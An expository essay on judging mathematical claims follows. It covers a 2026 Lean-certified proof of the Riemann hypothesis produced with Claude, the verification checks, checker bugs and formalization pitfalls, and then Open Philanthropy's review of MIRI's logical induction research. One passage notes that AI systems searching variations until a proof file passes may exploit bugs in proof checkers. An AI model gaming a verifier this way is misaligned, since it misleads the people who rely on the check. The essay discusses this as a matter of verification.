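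At a Stanford meeting in the spring, Tao had already proposed a different measure of success: "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions" (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). This requires what he called "proof digestion", which means simplifying a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it with earlier work. Perelman's proof met this standard early, since he lectured on it himself and others soon could too. An outsider can apply the test without training by finding out whether anyone has given a seminar on one of OpenAI's results and whether the specialists in the audience were satisfied with the answers.

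The test also depends on people having a reason to do the digesting. In Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Tao worries that young mathematicians are losing years of work to the rush, and that companies are using mathematics mainly to test their models. These young mathematicians would otherwise become the next generation of referees. Tao and others want their training to include tougher oral examinations, in which students must explain an argument without a model's help, and more use of AI to find patterns.

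## The Riemann hypothesis in 2026: a proof certified by computer before anyone understood it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Tristan Buckmaster on the Euler equations, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts had been hard to read, but Alpöge released no paper at all, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof a day later, although nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain all of it.

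### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

When s is 2, the terms add up to π²/6, or about 1.645. When s is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, but complex analysis gives exactly one natural way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has the form x + yi, where x is its real part.) The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to see, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part ½. The first is near ½ + 14.13i.

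The connection with primes goes back to Leonhard Euler, who found that the same sum is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × ⋯

This works because every whole number factors into primes in only one way. The zeros of the function therefore contain information about how the primes are spread out. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the example of the primes below a million. There are 78,498 of them, and a formula due to Gauss predicts about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the formula's error for numbers up to x is less than √x × ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For a million, this limit is about 550.

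Ignoring smaller factors, a zero with real part β produces errors of about x to the power β, so a larger real part means larger errors. For x = 10²⁰, the errors are about 10¹⁰ if β is ½ and 10¹⁵ if β is ¾. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers about what follows if no zero has a real part greater than ½.

Alpöge also claimed to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. One of these is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ⋯, which helps compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3.

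### Six weeks with Claude

Claude had already tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis once. According to Anthropic, when Claude was asked to resolve it in the summer of 2026, it found a smaller new result instead. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, worked to understand that result while Claude and another staff member formalized it.

The new attempt began on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's big release. According to the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results, about a method that became important in his own proof. He reached the proof late on Sunday 15 November and extended it to the generalized hypothesis the next day. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simplified setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that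 he also admits the proof uses methods outside his expertise that he does not yet understand well.

Alpöge called the timing of the announcement "horrible", but he rejects a cynical reading of it. Anthropic had begun trading on the Nasdaq the day before, after raising about $81 billion, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann*. Alpöge had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the Sunday night to ask when he could announce the result, and writes that there was "a constraint to respect".

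Outsiders have good reason to be wary of an announcement a company makes in the week it goes public. But anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the Lean files, and the result does not depend on Anthropic's motives. It is harder to check how much of the work Claude did, because the evidence is mostly Alpöge's own account, and he used an internal version of the model that outsiders cannot test.

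The Lean check covers little of what people said about the proof, including its length. Alpöge had claimed that the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, and many reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he said he had been joking. According to Business Standard, he told readers on X that he had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to this problem and could not produce a readable one, so he had gone for length. He had thought the pedantic wording would give the joke away, and apologised when it did not. He also agreed with critics that the Lean code was "full of garbage", though it compiled.

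In December, MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) was still reporting that he had a 250,000-page transcription and had chosen not to release it. The mistake about the page count could have led a reader to doubt the theorem, but the joke did not change the Lean files.

### What people checked by 21 November

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement of 21 November. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* describes Lean FRO as a non-profit founded in 2023 to improve Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative as a body that supports the shared library. In the statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" in the proof, after volunteers had spent the day on four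 checks.

1. **The code compiles.** All 175,187 files went through without an error. Dozens of people rebuilt the library separately and obtained the same proof file. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had questioned OpenAI's account of its manuscripts, kept a public log of the checks. As ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports, the log records a rebuild on an isolated machine that matched the original file in every one of its 61.5 billion bytes.
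2. **The theorem is the right one.** Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement that Mathlib already listed under the name "RiemannHypothesis".
3. **The proof adds no axioms.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones.
4. **Other checkers agree.** Programs written separately from Lean's own kernel also accepted the proof.

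The first check, that the project compiles, does not show that the proof is complete. An author who cannot prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will still compile the file, with a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one "sorry" lets through everything that depends on it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide to checking one's own work, therefore separates the question of whether a project compiles from the question of whether Lean is actually checking the proof.

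The axioms matter for the same reason, since anyone can prove the Riemann hypothesis in one line after adding it as an axiom. Alpöge's three axioms are general principles of reasoning, such as one that allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection. On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced a proof that extends his work to another family of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that this proof also assumes three outside results as axioms. A check the next day confirmed that the code builds and assumes exactly those three outside results, but someone still has to compare them with the published theorems they represent.

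For the fourth check, people first exported the proof as a list of statements and logical steps, with no code to run. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so malicious code in them could in principle interfere with a check. The next table shows the position on 22 November, based on accounts of Sutherland's log in *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), ENTER.CO and Head Topics.

| Checker | What it examined | Result |
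|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Each file separately | Accepted all of them; a second run, on the whole export, was still going |
| nanoda, written in the language Rust | The whole export | Accepted it in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The whole export | Accepted it in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Each file separately | Accepted all of them, after five needed a higher limit on computation |

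Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Neither he nor the other checkers had to follow the argument to do this, and the kernel checks a proof the same way whether a Fields medallist or a language model wrote it.

### Proving something other than what one meant

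A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot know what the author wanted to prove. Suppose that someone tries to formalize the twin prime conjecture as follows:

For every whole number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4.

In ordinary arithmetic this is correct. The author squared the difference so that it does not matter which prime is larger, and two different odd primes whose difference is at most 2 must be twins. But when Lean subtracts one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another, the answer has to be a natural number, so Lean gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. For N = 100, take p = 101 and q = 113. In Lean, 101 − 113 is 0, and 0² is no more than 4. This works for every N, because there is always a larger prime to use as q. A student could prove this version of the twin prime conjecture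 in a few lines, and every checker would rightly accept the proof.

An earlier attempt to formalize a proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran into similar trouble. In a discussion preserved in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, its author admitted that he had not fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on where a function is defined. He had since rebuilt the project and reported that it compiled cleanly without extra axioms.

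Alpöge avoided this risk by using a statement that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had put into Mathlib before his proof existed. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies an artificial one. The exclusion ensures that this artificial value cannot affect the hypothesis.

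A reader who accepts this sentence must still trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is much more complicated than the whole-number powers in Fermat's Last Theorem. Loeffler and Stoll's project offers some reassurance because it also proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. They would probably have had trouble proving it if they had defined the functions wrongly.

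Sutherland also tested the statement by checking whether Alpöge's theorem implies a different statement known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Some of these are elementary. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published one that mentions neither complex numbers nor the zeta function. For a whole number n, let D be the sum of its divisors and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when D ≤ H + e^H × ln H for every n. For n = 12, D is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. If Lean can derive a statement like this from Alpöge's theorem, someone who distrusts the definition of the zeta function has a much simpler statement to inspect.

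### The Collatz "disproof"

Accepting the proof also means trusting the checker. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Computers have tested every starting number up to more than 10²⁰ without finding an exception.

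In July 2026 a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker because both programs had faults. Nobody had found a number that never reaches 1.

A single fault of this kind can make it possible to prove anything. If a checker accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n, so every number equals every other. Any statement and its opposite then follow by the usual rules of logic.

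Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the standard reply that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good reason to use several versions, but the Collatz case shows its limits. Suppose a bogus proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing any one checker. If the checkers fail independently, its chance of passing two is one in a million. But if a tenth of the faults that let it past the first checker are also in the second, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. More checkers will not reduce this if they all have the same faults. Checkers for Lean must enforce the same rules, so different programmers can make the same mistake about a difficult rule, much as Hales and Ferguson could have shared a false assumption when they wrote their separate programs.

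AI systems make bugs in proof checkers a slightly worse problem. A system that tries thousands of variations until a file passes may find a rare bug, even if nobody asked it to look for one, whereas a mathematician who makes a slip is unlikely to hit one by accident.

The case for Alpöge's proof is stronger than the number of checkers suggests. According to the joint statement, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That guarantee directly addresses the kind of failure seen in July, although it has assumptions of its own. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a guarantee that covers Lean's logic has to assume something beyond it, which would worry few mathematicians.

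Mathematicians also expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, whereas a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have surprised nearly everyone. People soon began trying to shorten Alpöge's proof. If it had depended on a contradiction hidden in its 17 million lines, they would have had a good chance of finding it, because anything can be proved from a contradiction in very few lines. Instead, the argument they found still needed tens of thousands of lines.

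### From 17 million lines to an explanation

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published two shorter versions on 25 November that prove the same results as the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for a version meant to be easier to read and about 76,000 lines for a compact one. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day. At 1,000 lines a day, reading the original would take more than 47 years, and reading the compact version would take about eleven weeks. The compact version is also much shorter than Flyspeck, which took half a million lines.

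Gerd Faltings showed that he understood the repaired proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by simplifying it. The shorter Lean versions of the Riemann hypothesis proof are weaker evidence of understanding, because Claude did part of the work and Lean could confirm each change without anyone understanding the whole proof.

Part of the central idea is already visible, however. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument about a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. The elliptic curve y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16), which illustrated modularity in Wiles's proof, gives the numbers 0, −4 and −2 for the primes 7, 11 and 13. Under the version for curves, the number for a prime q has size at most 2√q, which is about 5.3, 6.6 and 7.2 for these primes. The square root corresponds to the ½ in Riemann's hypothesis.

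Stepanov bounded the number of solutions on a curve by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated zeros as often as they occur. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 but only two different zeros, because each counts three times. If a polynomial of degree 600 is zero at every solution, there are at most 600 solutions, and if each of those zeros counts 20 times, there are at most 600/20 = 30.

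Stepanov's idea was hard to use for ordinary primes because checking whether a zero is repeated involves differentiating a polynomial, and a whole number has no derivative. Alpöge writes that ideas from the simplified setting led him and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates the effect of repeating a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, a length that amazed Alpöge.

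Rubinstein has broken the main argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz's summary, one central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict in the same way for whole numbers. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ has a size of at least 1,024, so a proof that its size is less than 1,000 would give a contradiction.

An outline falls short of a proof that a specialist can check by reading. The second version of Rubinstein's account, which he wrote with help from Claude and two other AI systems, has 265 pages and gives no readable proof of several intermediate results. Two much longer texts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, try to translate the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. AI systems helped write both, and Root.cz reports that no independent person has reviewed either in full.

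On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note titled *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb, she drew on Alpöge's formalization, Sernau's shorter version and Rubinstein's guide, and removed the computational detail to show the main mechanism. Six pages cannot include everything in 76,000 lines, so a reader who wants to confirm the proof without a computer will have to find or reconstruct the rest. The note may turn out to be what specialists needed, but in early December nobody had published an explanation that specialists had followed from beginning to end.

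### Maynard, Bridson and the Clay prize

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote after the certification that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes James Maynard, the Fields medallist who improved Zhang's result on prime gaps, as "super excited" about the solution but finding it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

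Terence Tao had guessed in October that a proof might come around 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying afterwards that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did, which he compared to strip-mining. His assessment may soon be out of date if Rubinstein's and Holtz's accounts hold up. Hector Pasten had told Scientific American that a proof people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. He made understanding a condition, and Tao seems to agree with him on this.

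Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the news "an announcement of historic significance" and expected that understanding the proof would take time. The institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). It sets three conditions before it will consider paying the million dollars:

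- a qualifying outlet has published the solution;
- at least two years have passed since publication;
- mathematicians generally accept the solution.

If a journal published a full account at the start of 2027, the institute could not consider an award before 2029. It has not decided whether Alpöge could receive one. Bridson told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", and they provide no useful guidance on dividing the credit between a mathematician and a model.

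The two-year wait gives readers time to find a mistake, and computers have already done most of that checking for this proof. The word "unsolved" on the institute's website is therefore not a sign of doubt about the theorem. But the wait also gives mathematicians time to simplify the argument, teach it and decide who contributed what, none of which Lean has done. The institute also requires general acceptance. Many mathematicians already accept that the hypothesis is true and that Alpöge has proved it, but it is less clear whether they will accept the Lean files as a solution if efforts to explain the proof stall.

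### Masullo's 940 pages

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis online. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, is a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who says he spent twelve years on it. He used no AI. The manuscript has 940 pages, and there is no Lean version.

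Masullo had shown the work to other mathematicians months earlier, as Understanding AI reports, and Vakil had planned to host him for a year while he improved the text. Alpöge's announcement led Masullo to release it early. He calls it incomplete, and Datta writes that there are gaps in the logic. This is more candid than most announcements of famous proofs, but it means nobody yet has a finished argument to accept or reject.

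Outsiders can do much less to check Masullo's manuscript than Alpöge's code, because they cannot run it. Only specialists can tell whether its gaps are routine omissions or missing ideas, like the gap in Wiles's Euler system argument. The text is as long as about fifty ordinary research papers, so even willing specialists will need a long time to check it. Vakil's support is good evidence that Masullo is a serious mathematician with a serious project. But Vakil publicly emphasized that the work was entirely human, which does not imply that it is correct.

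Alpöge's theorem does not settle whether Masullo's proof is correct either. It makes his conclusion almost certainly true, but a proof of a true statement can still have a gap, and specialists can no longer hope to refute him by finding a counterexample. Now that the result is certified, they also have less reason to spend months on his manuscript. The best remaining reason is that a person found the argument and can answer questions about it. If Masullo can fill the gaps, mathematicians might learn why the hypothesis is true sooner from his 940 pages than from 17 million lines of Lean.

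## Logical induction: how a funder judged mathematics about AI it could not check

Before November 2026 most mathematicians were confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true, although nobody had proved it. Ordinary probability theory cannot be used to work out how confident they should have been, because it does not allow for doubt about mathematics. In 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a theory of this kind of doubt, which they called logical induction. They hoped that it would eventually help people build AI systems safely. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much of this research to fund, and found the research unusually hard to judge.

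### Doubt about what one could work out

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will print. You may not know the program's input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see, and then thinking won't help. Or you may know exactly what the program does, such as report whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have had time to work out the answer, which you could do by thinking alone.

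Probability theory handles the first kind of doubt well but fails on the second. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies in the logician's sense that the digit is a 7. So anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what it knows.

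When Yitang Zhang proved his bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but had no rule for how much to raise it.

### A market in mathematical statements

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day a slow process publishes a few more theorems, as a community of mathematicians might, and the market sets new prices.

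The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader uses all the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. It is efficient if the time it needs to choose its strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its holdings have a value under each way of calling statements true or false that is compatible with the published theorems and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed level in any of these cases, but can rise without limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

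If the market prices a statement at 70 cents and its opposite at 60 cents, a trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 30 cents, whichever it is. If the market made a mistake of this size with a new statement every day, the trader's profit would grow without limit and at no risk. A logical inductor can therefore make such a mistake only finitely many times.

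Philosophers have long defended the ordinary laws of probability in a similar way, by showing that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose probabilities break them. But this bookmaker may know logical facts that the bettor doesn't, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can find efficiently.

### A far-off digit of π

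Suppose that on day n the market prices the statement that a certain digit of π is a 7. The digit's position must grow so fast with n that neither the traders nor the program setting the prices has time to compute the digit that day. The positions might be 10, then 10¹⁰, then 10 to the power 10¹⁰, and so on.

If the price stays at 15 cents, a trader can keep selling shares, with only a few bets open at a time. After 1,000 settled bets, it has received $150. If the digits behave as if random, about 100 of them are 7s, so it has paid out $100, give or take about $10, and kept about $50. It can start with small stakes to limit losses from early bad luck, and after that its profit keeps growing. If the price stays at 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying instead. Both strategies stop working only if the price approaches 10 cents.

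Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. The market would still arrive at 10% if a tenth of the chosen digits are 7s and no efficient trader can find a pattern in them.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that a program can compute the prices of a logical inductor. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. It combines the efficient traders into a single large one, adding more of them each day, and finds such prices for the combined trader.

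This works only if the amount a trader buys changes smoothly with the price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price will trade at every price. If the trader instead buys ten shares at 40 cents, sells ten at 60 cents and adjusts gradually in between, it will make no trade at some price between the two.

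Many other properties follow from the same criterion. Three of them give an idea of the range:

- The price of each statement settles down, and the final prices obey the ordinary laws of probability.
- Prices can get ahead of proofs. If an efficient program produces a list of statements that are all provable, the market's price for the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find.
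- The market learns accurate probabilities for statements about its own current prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account, also stress that it places strong trust in its own reasoning.

The authors had collected 17 properties that people wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their program to have two, and proved that ten more followed. It cannot have all 17, because some conflict. For example, seeing more and more cases of a general statement will not always make the program certain of it. Jeffrey Lagarias's elementary version of the Riemann hypothesis is an inequality for every whole number n. If a statement of this form were true but unprovable, its price would stay below $1 however many cases were confirmed.

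The main limit is that the guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful bound on how long the program has to run first. If someone replaced the prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

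### Five results and twelve reviewers

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000. It explained the decision at length because it and other donors had found MIRI's work so hard to assess. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia on problems that did not belong to an established field, so few people clearly had the background to review its research.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Four technical advisers also wrote reviews: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and then the staff and advisers discussed it for a day.

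| Result | External reviews | How reviewers received it |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the proof assistant HOL to reason about its own proofs | 1 | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft on estimating the answers to hard computations | 2 | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities that respect logical relations between statements | 2 | Competent but not important |
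| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning from answers that arrive late | 2 | Added little, and had problems in its proofs |
| Logical induction | None | Open Philanthropy did not publish its two internal reviews |

MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. The published reviews cover earlier papers, including the two that led to logical induction.

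Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the external reviewers and the advisers different questions. He described them in an email to MIRI, which Soares (2016) reproduces in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The external reviewers would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited time. Beckstead did not want the external reviewers' opinion on AI risk. He left that to the advisers, who would say how much the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and how helpful more work like this would be.

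This division was sensible because a professor who studies learning algorithms can find a faulty proof without having any view on the dangers of AI. It also separated the truth of the theorems from the relevance claim, which here is that we can learn something useful about making real AI systems safe from theorems about an idealised reasoner.

### Checking the theorems

The reviewers could examine the mathematics in the usual way. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one external reviewer wrote that the theorems in *Inductive Coherence* "seem correct". In the paper on delayed answers, another reviewer found several problems in the proof of a lemma needed for the main theorem, but suspected that the authors could fix the proof with considerable effort.

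Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called this result incorrect. He later conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications of two of the disputed points. The exchange resembles the process Greiffenhagen's editors described, in which a referee reports a gap and the authors try to fill it.

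The reviewers also disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought an expert could reproduce the paper on delays in a couple of weeks and might need another month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two.

The first reviewer asked why the authors had ignored a standard method, which combines several forecasting rules and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make this method fail. In it, one coin toss decides a long run of outcomes, and the forecaster learns them only at the end of the run. If the coin lands heads, a rule that always predicts heads seems to have been right a thousand times, although it was right about only one toss. The standard method then gives that rule far too much weight. The second reviewer had doubts about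 this part of the paper. The published exchange doesn't settle them, but specialists could do so by working through the example. If they still disagreed, someone could formalize the proofs in Lean.

### Disagreeing about relevance

No such procedure exists for the relevance claim. Two advisers found no mathematical mistake in the paper on HOL but differed on how promising it was as safety research. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb, so problems about systems that prove theorems would probably never arise. The other also doubted that these problems would arise in practice, but saw room for legitimate disagreement and rated the paper about as promising as other safety research.

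The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* raised an objection that applies equally to logical induction. A guarantee about the distant future is little help in judging a system that thinks for a limited time and then acts. Such a system could be certain of something it has not proved and still satisfy the theorem, as long as it would eventually correct itself, but a system that never notices some pattern may be safe if it is suitably unsure.

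This adviser preferred research on flaws in working systems. For example, Q-learning, a common method of training AI systems through rewards, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had recently found a modified version that corrects this. But the adviser also said the work might turn out to matter because they had misunderstood MIRI's result, which they called "very possible".

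The adviser who reviewed the paper on delays was less dismissive of the whole subject. This adviser saw one relatively good reason to work on it, that systems we understand better in theory are likely to be safer, but otherwise did not think it especially relevant to safety. The adviser thought the paper itself hardly touched the problem.

Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Engineers use probability theory to understand systems that deal with uncertainty about the world. He wanted a similar theory for systems that are uncertain about the results of long computations, because he thought people could not make smarter-than-human AI reliable without understanding in principle how it reasons. He traced most of the disagreement to the questions of how hard it would be to make such AI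 safe without that understanding, and whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first.

Neither question is about logic, so specialists in the theorems have little advantage in answering them. To see how much the two questions matter, we can break the relevance claim into four steps and give each an invented probability. Each probability assumes that the steps above it hold.

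| Step | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will often have to guess at things it has no time to work out | 90% | 90% |
| People will need a theory of how it does this to make it safe | 50% | 80% |
| Theorems about idealised reasoners will help to provide that theory | 30% | 60% |
| The theory will arrive in time and developers will use it | 20% | 50% |
| All four | 2.7% | 21.6% |

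The supporter ends up eight times as confident as the sceptic, although they may agree about every theorem. Checking the proofs again would not reduce their disagreement.

### What the reviews led to

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research the funder might support. It judged that the reviewed work was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might simply understand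 the topics better.

The staff thought they could justify any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. They chose $500,000 partly because they might have misjudged the work and partly for reasons that had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. It had also drawn people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

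MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. It mainly objected that *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays had led directly to logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to respect logical relations, such as the fact that two statements cannot both be true, and the paper on delays showed how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of a digit. Soares agreed that neither was compelling on its own, and said he had thought of them as a single result. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and logical induction was its way of combining them.

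This is a fair complaint about reviewing papers one at a time, but MIRI could make it convincingly only because it already had the later result. MIRI also conceded that its explanations might have been weak.

Another part of MIRI's case is harder to assess. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. In comments that Soares published, his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky added that the ideas that finally make AI safe will probably look so simple that a reviewer thinks, "Oh I could have thought of that." If both predictions are right, unimpressed reviewers are only weak evidence against the research. But an outsider then has very little evidence in its favour, because many unimportant results also look simple.

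### One favourable review

Garrabrant and colleagues released their paper in September 2016. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and the increase depended on raising the other half elsewhere.

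Open Philanthropy (2017) gives two main reasons for the increase. It had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It had also received a "very positive review" of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated the researcher outstanding. Nobody comparable had previously been so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

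On balance, Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical that the research was valuable. But it had become more confident in a weaker claim, that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably fund research on that basis. If a grant has a 5% chance of producing something worth a hundred times its cost, its expected value is five times its cost, even though it will probably produce nothing.

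But it is hard for anyone else to judge how much the review should have counted. Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, Open Philanthropy gave outsiders the reviewer's credentials but not the reviewer's arguments, and it did not name the reviewer. It mentions the review when discussing its earlier difficulty in judging technical quality, so the reviewer may have been praising the mathematics rather than its relevance. Good mathematics does not establish relevance, though it makes relevance somewhat more plausible, because a deep theory is more likely to be useful than a shallow one.

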